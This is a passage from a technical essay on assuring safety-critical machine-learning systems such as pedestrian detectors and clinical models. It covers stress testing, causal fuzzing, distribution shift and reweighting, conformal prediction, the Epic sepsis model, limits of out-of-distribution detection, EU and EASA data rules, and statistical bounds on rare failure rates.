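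Stress tests, which use inputs chosen to check for a particular behaviour, revealed the differences. To stress-test a pedestrian detector, a team could compare its miss rates for people with and without wheelchairs, or test it on images from a new camera. The team could also brighten individual images slightly and check that the detector still finds the same people.

The results of a stress test apply to the trained network that was tested, not to the procedure that produced it. If a supplier retrains its detector on the same images and gets the same score on held-out data, the new network may still have a weakness at dusk that the old one did not have, so the carmaker has to repeat the stress tests. It may also need different tests, because a suite built from the old network's failures may miss those of the new one. In a mathematical analysis of simple networks, D'Amour and colleagues constructed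 a small shift in the inputs that tripled the error of the network it targeted but hardly affected another with the same ordinary test score.

Training several networks can be useful in itself, because where they disagree, the training data did not determine the answer. Agreement is weaker evidence, since all the COVID-19 networks might agree about an X-ray because of the letters on it. A team that trains 50 networks and keeps the one with the best results at dusk also needs fresh images to measure its performance, because its score is probably partly due to luck.

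### Following an influence through a causal graph

A single change often alters several inputs together. If a patient goes to another hospital, the hospital's name on the record changes, and so may the scanner's contrast. *Towards Reliable Testing of Machine Unlearning* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026) proposes a test that accounts for this. Machine unlearning means updating a model so that it no longer depends on certain information. In the paper's main example, a regulator orders a developer to remove the influence of hospitals' identities from a model that diagnoses lung disease. Deleting the hospital's name is not enough, because a patient's postcode or the scanner's settings can also reveal the hospital.

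The proposed test, called causal fuzzing, starts from a causal graph of the inputs. A tester changes the target variable, such as the hospital, and uses the graph to decide which other inputs should change as a result. The tester then runs the model on the original and altered inputs and averages the absolute differences between its outputs. By holding some inputs fixed, the tester can also estimate how much of the target variable's influence passes through each of the others. The developer receives a list of pathways ranked by strength. The tester needs no access to the model's internals.

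Mazhar and Galhotra tried causal fuzzing on three data sets about income, drug use and heart disease. After they removed smoking from a model of heart disease, two standard measures of a variable's importance suggested that smoking had a negligible influence. Causal fuzzing found that it had a substantial influence through blood pressure and body-mass index. In the data on drug use, education seemed to matter little overall because it had two strong effects that nearly cancelled out. It lowered the predicted risk through conscientiousness and raised it through extraversion. Education would matter overall in a new population where its link with extraversion was the same but its link with conscientiousness was weaker.

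For the smoking result, the study simulated unlearning by retraining the model without the smoking data, so the retrained model had never received any information about who smoked. It responded to blood pressure, which may be sensible in a model of heart disease. Whether this counts as a failure depends on why the data was removed. A regulator who wants a model to treat hospitals equally would object if the hospital influenced the output through postcodes. But a patient who asks for a record to be deleted has no reason to object to the use of blood pressure in general.

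The test can also give a wrong answer if the graph is wrong. Suppose the model's risk score rises by 0.01 for each unit of blood pressure and, according to the graph and its equations, smoking raises blood pressure by five units. The test will then report that smoking has an influence of 0.05. If smoking and blood pressure were correlated only because stress increases both, making someone smoke would leave their blood pressure unchanged, and the true influence would be zero. The model would give the same outputs in both cases, so further queries could not reveal the mistake.

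A missing arrow is more dangerous, because it can make a model look safer than it is. If smoking reduces exercise but the graph omits this, the tester will not change exercise along with smoking, and the report will leave out any influence smoking has through exercise. Mazhar and Galhotra treat their graphs as rough hypotheses, and they knew the true structure only for the partly synthetic heart-disease data. They leave open how quickly the test becomes less useful as the graph becomes less accurate. One of their suggestions is to repeat the test with several plausible graphs and report a degree of assurance instead of a pass or fail. In the blood-pressure example, the tester would then report an influence between 0 and 0.05.

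### What an adaptable agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an observer can reconstruct a causal graph from a near-optimal agent's decisions. A small invented example shows how the reconstruction works.

Suppose an agent must rely on either a camera or a radar. The camera scores 1 without glare and 0 with it, while the radar always scores 0.7. Street lamps are the only source of glare, and a lit lamp causes it with an unknown probability $q$. An experimenter lights the lamps with probability $p$ and tells the agent the value of $p$, but the agent cannot see the lamps. The camera's expected score is $1 - pq$, so the best choice switches from camera to radar when $pq$ exceeds 0.3. If an optimal agent switches at $p = 0.5$, the experimenter can infer that $q$ is 0.6 without measuring glare.

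An imperfect agent reveals $q$ less precisely. Regret is the difference between the best possible expected score and the agent's own. If the regret may be as high as 0.03, the agent could switch anywhere between $p = 0.45$ and $p = 0.55$, and the experimenter would put $q$ somewhere between about 0.55 and 0.67. Richens and Everitt prove a general version of this. If an agent's regret is at most $\delta$ under every change in a large class, an observer can construct a causal model whose probabilities $P'$ satisfy

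$$|P'(v_i \mid pa_i) - P(v_i \mid pa_i)| \leq \gamma(\delta)$$

where $v_i$ is the value of a variable and $pa_i$ the values of its direct causes. The error bound $\gamma$ is zero for an optimal agent and grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. Observations alone almost never determine the effects of all interventions, so it is striking that decisions about a single goal can do so.

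The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent must do well under all mixtures of local interventions on the environment. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as "switch the lamp on", and a mixture applies several of these with chosen probabilities.
- The agent knows which change has taken place. An agent that can manage without this information also satisfies the condition.
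- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine its score.
- The best decision depends on the environment. If the radar were always better, an agent that always chose it would be optimal without having learned anything about glare.
- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, for example one in which a variable affects only the spread of an outcome and never its average.

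The causal model covers only variables that affect the agent's score. Saying that the agent has "learned" this model means that an observer could in principle work it out from the agent's decisions, not that an engineer could find a diagram of it inside the network.

Using the theorem to certify a detector would be as circular as using it to obtain a graph, and a team would first have to prove that the theorem's conditions hold. There are infinitely many mixtures of interventions, and a test campaign can cover only a finite number. The interventions also apply to every variable in a set that includes all the common causes, including variables nobody has listed and conditions nobody can set, such as fog. To measure regret, the team would need to know the best possible decision in each case. If the regret is not zero, the reconstructed model may be missing weak causal relations.

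A pedestrian detector at least satisfies the condition about decisions, because labelling an image does not move the people in it. A complete automated car violates the condition because its braking changes what other drivers do. Richens and Everitt expect the proof can be extended to such cases, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a paper whose title claims a similar result "even under mediation". Such an extension would remove only this condition.

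The theorem is more useful for rejecting claims. A supplier might promise that its training method, using only labelled images from one source, will produce a near-optimal classifier under every shift in the features or the labels. Richens and Everitt point out that the method would then have to identify whether the labels cause the features or the reverse, which generally cannot be determined from such data without further assumptions. An assessor can therefore ask what assumptions the supplier made, or what other data it used, before running any tests.

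### Opening the box

If tests on inputs leave several possible rules, the network's internals might help to choose between them. Full access does rule out many explanations, but several can remain. Consider a tiny invented network that raises an alarm when exactly one of two sensors reports a pedestrian. Let $a$ be the camera's confidence that someone is there and $b$ the radar's. The network computes

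$$r = \max(a, b) - \min(a, b), \qquad s = \min(a, 1 - b) + \min(1 - a, b)$$

and raises the alarm if $r + s$ is at least 1. When both sensors are certain, so that $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, $r$ and $s$ are both 1 if the sensors disagree and both 0 if they agree. An engineer who disables $s$ finds that the network still gives the right answer in all four cases, and may conclude that it works by computing $r$. A colleague who disables $r$ can conclude with equal justification that it works by computing $s$.

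The choice of explanation affects what the engineers expect on other inputs. If both sensors give uncertain readings, with $a = b = 0.5$, then $r$ is 0 and $s$ is 1. The first engineer would predict no alarm, but the network raises one. In a network this small, the two engineers would soon notice both computations. Knowing whether another explanation fits equally well is much harder in a network with millions of parameters.

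In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) would expect several explanation methods to give the same explanation in comparable cases, but they argue that this is not enough, because the methods may all agree and still be wrong. Each method must therefore first give consistent explanations for closely related cases. Even then, there is typically no known correct explanation to compare the results with, and any description simple enough to understand leaves something out.

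An explanation can still suggest which experiments to run. In the COVID-19 study, the saliency maps highlighted the letters, and swapping the letters then showed that they affected the output. Neither step required a complete account of the network. If the developers removed the letters from their images and trained again, however, they would have to test the new network too, because it might rely even more on the position of the shoulders.

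## Assumptions about the distribution of data

A test result describes only the inputs in the test. Engineers who expect a similar failure rate after deployment are making an assumption about how the test inputs relate to those the system will receive in use.

### What a test score takes for granted

The strongest common assumption is that the data are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. If each example $z_i$ consists of an input and its correct answer, then

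$$p(z_1, \dots, z_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i)$$

Under the i.i.d. assumption, all examples come from the same distribution $p$, and knowing some of them gives no information about the others. If test scenes and future scenes are i.i.d., the share of failures in the test estimates the future failure rate, and standard formulas give the margin of error. Video frames violate independence. Thirty frames of the same man in one second give little more information than one frame, so a test on a million frames may contain only thousands of distinct scenes.

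Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independent and identically distributed data, because it requires only that every ordering of the examples be equally probable. If a model fails on ten of 100 scenes, and a tester draws scenes at random without replacement, each failure makes a failure on the next draw less likely. The draws are therefore not independent, but they are still exchangeable because every order is equally probable. Exchangeability permits arguments about rank. For example, the last of 100 exchangeable scenes has a 1% chance of being the hardest.

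Teams often shuffle their data and set part of it aside for testing. Shuffling makes the test examples exchangeable with the training examples, but it doesn't make future examples exchangeable with either. Even a test on later data may cover only familiar sources. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* describes a model that scored 0.777 on later claims, measured by PR-AUC, which summarises how well a model finds positive cases without raising false alarms. But 95.4% of those claims came from healthcare providers who were also in the training data. When the developers withheld 24 of the 123 providers from training and tested the model on them, it scored 0.677. This lower score is a better guide for a new practice, while 0.777 is relevant to providers who already use the model.

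A sample is representative if the characteristics that matter occur in it about as often as in use. The unweighted failure rate on such a sample estimates the failure rate in use. Representativeness is relative to a list of characteristics, so a test set can have the right share of rainy scenes but not of wheelchair users. Random sampling from real use would also match the frequencies of unlisted characteristics, apart from chance variation, but before launch there is no real use to sample. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes a related "specification paradox", in which engineers use representative data to teach behaviour they cannot specify, yet must specify the conditions to decide what the data should represent.

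A process is stationary if the joint distribution of any stretch of it does not depend on when the stretch begins. Stationary data can still be dependent. Rain in one hour may make rain in the next more likely, as long as that relationship does not change over time. Stationarity lets engineers apply last year's distribution to next year, although they need a long record to estimate it if the data are strongly dependent. A new scanner, road layout or disease can suddenly make the assumption false.

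### Three kinds of shift

When the distribution in use differs from the one in testing, it helps to ask which part of it has changed. The joint distribution of inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$ can be split in two ways:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs (covariate shift) | $p(x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | It rains more, but a person in the rain is still a pedestrian |
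| Class frequencies (label shift) | $p(y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | A disease becomes more common, but its symptoms do not change |
| Relation between input and answer (concept shift) | $p(y \mid x)$ | Possibly $p(x)$ | Doctors redefine a disease, so the same patient record gets a different label |

Engineers who monitor deployed systems use the terms data drift, label drift and concept drift. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, notes that correct answers are often unavailable during operation, so monitors use data drift and label drift as proxies for performance.

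A hospital that wanted to predict which patients would miss their MRI appointments encountered an input shift. *From prediction to practice* reports that the model's AUC was 0.65 in validation and 0.61 in a 13-month live test, during which staff did not act on its predictions. Prostate scans had risen from 2–3% of appointments in the training period to 5%. The model's most informative feature, the entry "None Given" as the reason for an appointment, was also becoming less common, which was probably a more awkward change. If staff had simply begun to fill in the field more carefully, the entry no longer identified the same patients, and the relation between input and answer had changed too.

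A change in class frequencies can alter a score even if the model separates the classes as well as before. In the insurance study, the PR-AUC was 0.881 in the first month and 0.777 over the whole year, while the share of refused claims fell from 44.8% to 33.0%. The ordinary AUC, which does not depend on that share, fell by only 0.035. Relying on PR-AUC alone would therefore have meant overestimating how much the model's ability to separate the classes had declined.

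### Correcting for more rain

Suppose a pedestrian detector fails in 0.1% of clear scenes and 2% of rainy ones. If 5% of the test scenes are rainy, its measured failure rate is

$$0.95 \times 0.1\% + 0.05 \times 2\% = 0.195\%$$

The carmaker then sells the car in a region where 30% of scenes are rainy. The rate there is

$$0.70 \times 0.1\% + 0.30 \times 2\% = 0.67\%$$

The detector now fails more than three times as often, although neither it nor its performance in rain has changed.

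The carmaker can calculate the new rate from the old test by reweighting. Each scene receives the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{use}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}$$

Each rainy scene has a weight of 0.30/0.05, or 6, and each clear scene has a weight of 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. In a test of 100,000 scenes, the detector fails in 95 of the 95,000 clear scenes and 100 of the 5,000 rainy ones. After weighting, there are 70 failures in clear scenes and 600 in rainy ones, or 670 per 100,000 scenes.

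Reweighting the test results works only if somebody recorded which scenes were rainy. The test must also include every condition that occurs in use. If the test had no snow, the weight for snow would have a denominator of zero, and reweighting could not supply the missing result.

Reweighting also requires the failure rate within each condition to stay the same. Suppose the 2% failure rate in rain is an average of 1% in light rain and 6% in heavy rain, which made up a fifth of the rainy test scenes. If half of the rainy scenes in the new region have heavy rain, the detector fails in 3.5% of rainy scenes there, and its overall failure rate is 1.12% instead of 0.67%. Recording the intensity of the rain would fix this, but the same problem could recur with any other unrecorded variable that affects the failure rate, such as spray from lorries or the angle of the camera.

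The technique also lets engineers make a test deliberately unrepresentative. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) recommends simulating hazardous situations far more often than they occur, then reweighting the results to estimate the real risk. In its runway-detection example, 57.2% of the chosen samples fell in regions where the detector failed, compared with 0.6% of samples drawn in the ordinary way, so the same effort yields many more failures to study. But the weights come from a fitted model of normal operations, and if that model underestimates how often a hazard such as fog occurs, the estimated risk will be too low.

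### Why unlabelled data are not enough

Cars and hospitals collect huge amounts of unlabelled data, but a model's accuracy cannot be estimated from these data if the distribution can shift arbitrarily. For any set of new inputs, the correct answers could match all of the model's answers or none of them, and the unlabelled data would be the same in either case.

The second world makes no sense for pedestrians, because a person is still a person whether or not the model detects them. But less extreme ambiguities are realistic. Suppose a hospital's alarm for a disease goes off for 60% of patients who have the disease and 4% of those who don't, and 2% of patients have it. The alarm then goes off for about 5.1% of all patients. One winter, this rate rises to 6%.

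If the illness has become more common but looks the same, the hospital can solve for its new frequency $\pi$:

$$0.60\,\pi + 0.04\,(1 - \pi) = 0.06$$

If the disease has become more common, about 3.6% of patients now have it, and 36% of the alarms are right. But the disease may be as common as before, and a new thermometer that reads slightly high may have raised the false alarm rate from 4% to 4.9%. In that case, only 20% of the alarms are right. The alarm rate is 6% either way, so staff must check some patients or make an assumption about what changed.

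A causal argument can make an assumption plausible. Diseases cause symptoms, so a seasonal wave of infection may well change how common a disease is without changing its symptoms. When a laboratory adopts a new method, there is reason to expect that test results for the disease will change while its frequency stays the same.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction attaches a guaranteed margin of error to the answers of any model, including a black box. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, needs labelled examples that the developers did not use in training.

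Suppose a model estimates the distance to a pedestrian, and engineers want a range that contains the true distance 99% of the time. They proceed as follows:

1. They run the model on 999 labelled scenes and record the size of each error.
2. They sort the errors and take the 990th smallest, $\hat q$.
3. For each new scene, they report the model's estimate plus or minus $\hat q$.

If the new scene is exchangeable with the 999 others, its error is equally likely to occupy any of 1,000 ranks. The chance that it is among the 990 smallest is therefore at least 99%. In general, for $n$ scenes and a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, engineers take the error with rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, and the range $C$ satisfies

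$$P\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

The model can be as bad as it likes. A poor model merely produces a range too wide to be useful.

The 99% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets and over all scenes. With 999 scenes per calibration set, about one set in 20 will be so easy that the true coverage is below 98.4%. The average over scenes matters more. The range might contain the true distance in 99.5% of clear scenes and 89.5% of rainy ones, which averages to 99% if 5% of scenes are rainy. If 30% are rainy, coverage drops to 96.5%, so the range misses the true distance 3.5% of the time instead of 1%.

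Researchers have recovered parts of the guarantee without exchangeability. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues showed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) that the weights used for the failure rate can also correct the ranks. This restores the full guarantee if the engineers know the weights and only the inputs have shifted. The engineers can also calibrate separately in rain and in clear weather. But a calibration set of 999 scenes with 5% rain contains only about 50 rainy ones, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99. With fewer, the method can only return an infinitely wide range.

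Gibbs, Cherian and Candès extended this idea to overlapping groups and families of shifts in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2025), but engineers must choose the family beforehand. For gradual change, Barber, Candès and colleagues gave recent examples more weight in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2023). They measured how far each old example departs from exchangeability with the new one, and proved that the loss of coverage is at most a weighted sum of these measures. This bound shows when the loss will be small, but it seldom gives a number for a safety case because the measures are usually unknown.

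A different approach drops all assumptions about the data. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Gibbs and Candès adjust the error rate after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a small step size. Each miss widens the next range, and each success narrows it slightly. With a target of 1% and a step of 0.005, the share of misses over 100,000 predictions will be within 0.2 percentage points of the target, however the weather changes. But the method must receive the true value soon after each prediction, and it guarantees only a long-run average. A car could therefore meet the target even if most of its misses came at the start of storms.

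### The Epic sepsis model

A well-known case from medicine shows how hard it can be to tell which kind of shift has occurred. Epic Systems, a US vendor of health record software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) describes how researchers at the University of Michigan tested the first version on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it.

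Epic had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, but the Michigan team found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of the hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to the University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

A difference in sepsis prevalence cannot by itself explain the gap, because AUC does not depend on class frequencies. The two analyses also labelled sepsis differently. Epic counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of US health agencies and ignored scores from after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the clinically meaningful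 one. The fall from Epic's figures to 0.63 thus comes partly from a change in $p(y \mid x)$ caused by the choice of labels, and not only from new patients.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUC of 0.65 for the model, so Michigan was not an outlier, though results varied greatly between studies.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the first version in all four. The comparison probably favours the second version somewhat. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* notes that this version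 was trained using Sepsis-3, an international definition, which the 2026 validation also used to decide who had sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

Differences between sites remain large even after local tuning. To catch 60% of cases, the alert threshold, on a scale from 0 to 100, had to be 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases.

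Class frequencies also affect the share of alerts that are correct. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the model was best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, with an AUC of 0.92, but only 20% of its alerts were correct. At Oregon Health & Science University, the AUC was 0.85 and 26% of alerts were correct. Sepsis occurred in 1.8% of the encounters analysed in Cleveland and 6.4% of those in Oregon. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, and the model's error rates there had stayed the same, about half of MetroHealth's alerts would have been correct.

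These figures exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour before a blood count was available. The study left them out on Epic's advice, and they made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

### Drift after deployment

A model can also lose accuracy in the hospital where it passed its tests. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) compared four clinical AI systems before and after deployment in one large healthcare organisation. None kept its validation performance, although nobody had retrained them or changed their thresholds. Calibration often deteriorated before any fall in AUC was detectable.

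AUC can react late because it depends only on how a model ranks patients. If every estimated risk becomes 20% too high, the AUC stays the same. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017. Its AUC rose from 0.860 on those data to an average of 0.875 over the next six years, while its average daily error in predicting how many beds the hospital would need grew from 0.04 to 7.42.

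In Kopanitsa's study, missing inputs and late data were early signs of worse performance, and were more closely associated with it than changes in the patients were. This is useful because a hospital can count missing inputs immediately, whereas confirming diagnoses takes time. The evidence is modest because it comes from four anonymised systems in a single organisation, and because the study was observational, so some other change may have caused both the missing data and the errors.

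A model's performance often declines over time, but not inevitably. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites work by Vela and colleagues in which performance fell in 91% of 128 combinations of models and data sets, and it warns against treating this as a forecast for any particular tool. It also advises hospitals to find the cause of a decline (a question of attribution) before they retrain, because retraining suits a change in patients but won't repair a broken data feed.

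### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Nobody can list every shift in advance, so the main approach is out-of-distribution detection, in which the system recognises unfamiliar inputs and hands them to a safer fallback. Monitors for stated operating limits compare a speed or an altitude with a number that engineers chose. An out-of-distribution detector instead learns from the training data what ordinary inputs look like, so it could in principle catch a hazard that nobody had identified.

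Most methods for detecting novel inputs measure how far an input lies from the training examples, or estimate how probable it would be among them. Distances between raw pixels are of little use, so the methods usually compare features inside a neural network, which tend to omit whatever did not matter in training. In one experiment that Dietterich describes, a network learned six classes of everyday images and then received images from four new classes. Most of the new images landed near the centre of its feature space, away from the known classes, but others landed among the known classes, where no distance threshold could separate them. Large general-purpose vision models have much richer features and have improved detection considerably, although Dietterich adds that no method can be guaranteed to detect all novelty.

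In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues examined when detection can succeed. They call detection learnable for a class of situations if a single algorithm, given enough ordinary examples and no others, gets as close as desired to the best available detector in every situation in the class. Detection is not learnable for the class of all possible situations, except in trivial cases.

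Inputs from outside a system's operational design domain are hard to detect when they overlap with inputs from inside it. Suppose hazy frames make up 1% of the frames inside a car's domain and 50% of those outside it. If one frame in 10,000 comes from outside, nearly all hazy frames come from inside, and a detector makes the fewest errors by accepting them. If one frame in ten comes from outside, most hazy frames do too, and the detector should reject them. The training data contain only frames from inside the domain, so they look the same in both cases, and no algorithm can learn from them which rule to use.

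Judging the detector on its AUC, which does not depend on how common foreign inputs are, does not fully remove this problem. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended their analysis to AUC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* and found that impossibility results remain. One still cannot tell from the ordinary data which kinds of frame are most common outside the domain.

Detection may still not be learnable even if ordinary and foreign inputs never overlap. Fang and colleagues proved that, in that case, detectors built from standard fully connected networks can learn the task only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital camera can produce only finitely many images, but for the colour image of six million values described earlier, that number has about 15 million digits. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution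 (OOD) Detection*, proved a stronger negative result: without further assumptions, every possible detector can fail on non-overlapping inputs, even if the algorithm can choose how many examples to collect.

They also found assumptions that make detection possible. If every foreign input is more than some known distance $\tau$ from every ordinary one, a simple rule works:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ if } \min_{s \in S} d(x, s) \leq \tau$$

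Here $S$ is the set of training examples and $d$ measures distance. The rule never accepts a foreign input, because anything within $\tau$ of an ordinary example must be ordinary. It rejects many ordinary inputs at first, but fewer as examples accumulate. If the ordinary inputs lie within a region of known size, engineers can calculate beforehand how many examples they need. Detection is also learnable if the two distributions do not overlap and either one is smooth enough.

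These results are consistent with detectors' good benchmark scores, because the foreign images in benchmarks often look very different. They give less support to a safety case, in which engineers would have to justify a value of $\tau$ for hazards nobody has seen. A photograph of a cat is far from every road scene, but a road under ten centimetres of clear water may be very close to a wet one. Fang and colleagues conclude that engineers should not expect a universal detector and need different ones for different settings. In an assurance argument, engineers can therefore claim that a detector recognises smoke, or images from another make of camera, if tests support this, but not that it recognises every new kind of input.

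### How often an alarm is right

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one frame in 10,000 is outside the domain, and a monitor catches 95% of these and raises false alarms on 1% of the rest. Among a million frames, 100 are outside, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

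At 30 frames a second, the car would get about 1,080 false alarms an hour. The false alarm rate would have to fall from one frame in 100 to about one in 10,500 for half the alarms to be right.

A monitor like this can still be useful if the response to an alarm is mild. A car can repeat its sensor check or increase its distance from the car in front in response to a probably false alarm, but it cannot stop on a motorway a thousand times an hour. Requiring several alarms in a row helps only if the false ones are scattered, and they often cluster, as with the phantom stop signs.

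The 95% detection rate needs similar care, because foreign frames arrive in runs. A monitor that misses 5% of the frames in every flood will detect each flood almost immediately. One that misses every frame of one flood in 20 has the same detection rate per frame, but misses that flood entirely. Engineers should therefore measure the detection rate per event as well as per frame.

An unfamiliarity monitor also misses the shift in the rain example. It accepts each rainy frame because similar frames were in the training set, and the failure rate still rises from 0.195% to 0.67%. To detect the shift, the carmaker has to count rainy scenes over weeks and compare their share with the 5% in its safety case. This is much easier than recognising unfamiliar inputs, and it doesn't require labelling pedestrians.

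### Legal requirements for data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk AI systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties and reflect the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will be used. Developers must state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent, and identify gaps in the data. The Act gives no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative", so developers have to justify their own.

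The duties for high-risk systems were to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Article 10 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which the Act leaves to sector-specific rules.

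The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. They cannot apply until EASA adopts them. EASA's earlier concept paper on machine learning (2024) asks applicants to show that their data are complete and representative with respect to the operational design domain. Data are complete if they sufficiently cover the whole domain, and representative if their key characteristics are distributed as they are in operation.

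The demands for representative data and for coverage of rare conditions conflict. If one landing in 100,000 takes place in freezing fog, a representative set of 100,000 landings contains about one example, which is too few to train or test on. A set of the same size with 1,000 such landings covers the fog properly but makes it 1,000 times too common. A developer can satisfy both demands by collecting the second set, recording the conditions of every landing, and reweighting the test results to the frequencies expected in service.

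## Inferring rare failure rates from test results

Reweighting changes how much each failure counts, so it doesn't help when a test produces no failures, as often happens with a good system. The measured failure rate is then zero, but the true rate almost certainly isn't, so engineers need an upper limit on the true rate to compare with the acceptance criterion.

### What a clean record can support

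Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial, independently of the other trials. Its chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below $p$, engineers choose $n$ so that a system at $p$ or worse would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

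The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

The same rule works for distances. Burton and his co-authors cite a target of one collision per 3.85 million km. Showing that the target is met requires about 11.6 million km without a collision, which would take a hundred cars about 230 days if each drove 500 km a day. If they have one collision during the test, the required distance rises from $3/p$ to about $4.7/p$, or 18.3 million km.

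Rarer kinds of harm take longer to rule out. The research organisation RAND gives US rates for 2013 of 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show that it matches human drivers on injuries, a fleet would need to drive about 3.9 million miles without one. For deaths, it would need 275 million miles without one, well above the 170 million driverless miles used in Waymo's comparison with human drivers.

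The 95% means that a car exactly at the limit would fail the test 19 times in 20. It is not the probability that the car is safe enough. Safer cars often fail too. A car whose true collision rate is a third of the limit has only a 37% chance of driving 11.6 million km without a collision, and at a tenth of the limit the chance is 74%. A maker that wants to pass at the first attempt therefore needs a car with a collision rate far below the limit.

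### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that the trials match the conditions of use. If 5% of the 11.6 million km were driven in rain, those 580,000 km support a claim of at most one collision per 190,000 km in rain. If the maker then sells the car in a region where 30% of driving is in rain, and the car has collisions only in rain, its overall rate could be one per 640,000 km. That is six times the limit, yet such a car would be about as likely to finish the original test without a collision as a car exactly at the limit.

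Independence fails if the cars keep driving the same roads. A hundred cars could cover the whole distance on the same 500 km of road. In the extreme case, where the outcome on each stretch was the same on every pass, the 11.6 million km would contain only 500 independent kilometres.

Testers must also notice every failure. A collision is obvious, but testers can find a detector's misses only by checking its output against the ground truth. If the checks catch half of the misses, testers need $6/p$ trials instead of $3/p$.

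Another assumption is that the team reports every attempt. Suppose the team makes a fix and restarts the test after each collision, but the fixes do nothing and the collision rate stays exactly at the limit. Each attempt has a 5% chance of finishing without a collision, so ten attempts have about a 40% chance of producing at least one clean finish. A reviewer who sees only the last attempt will take it as proof that the collision rate is below the limit.

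Finally, $p$ has to stay the same throughout testing. A software update can change it, so strictly, the count of test miles restarts with every update. The blog post *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles* concludes that no fixed version will get hundreds of millions of miles of testing until fleets are massive. Fleets are now approaching that size. If each of the 3,791 robotaxis in Waymo's flood recall drove 200 miles a day, they would cover 275 million miles in about a year. Those miles would all test the same version only if the software stayed unchanged all year, with any faults found in that time left unfixed.

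The post also argues that tests of the previous version are still useful evidence, because successive versions are very similar. Classical calculations like RAND's cannot use this evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares RAND's approach with other statistical methods for autonomous vehicles. A Bayesian calculation, for example, starts from a prior probability, which expresses what the engineers believed before the test. Suppose they are 80% sure that the new version has a tenth of the permitted collision rate, and assign the other 20% to its being exactly at the limit. They will then be 95% sure of the lower rate after about 6.7 million km without a collision. If the old evidence justified only 50%, they would need 12.6 million km, which is more than the classical figure. Because a favourable prior can greatly reduce the driving required, a reviewer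 should examine the prior as closely as the test itself.

### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

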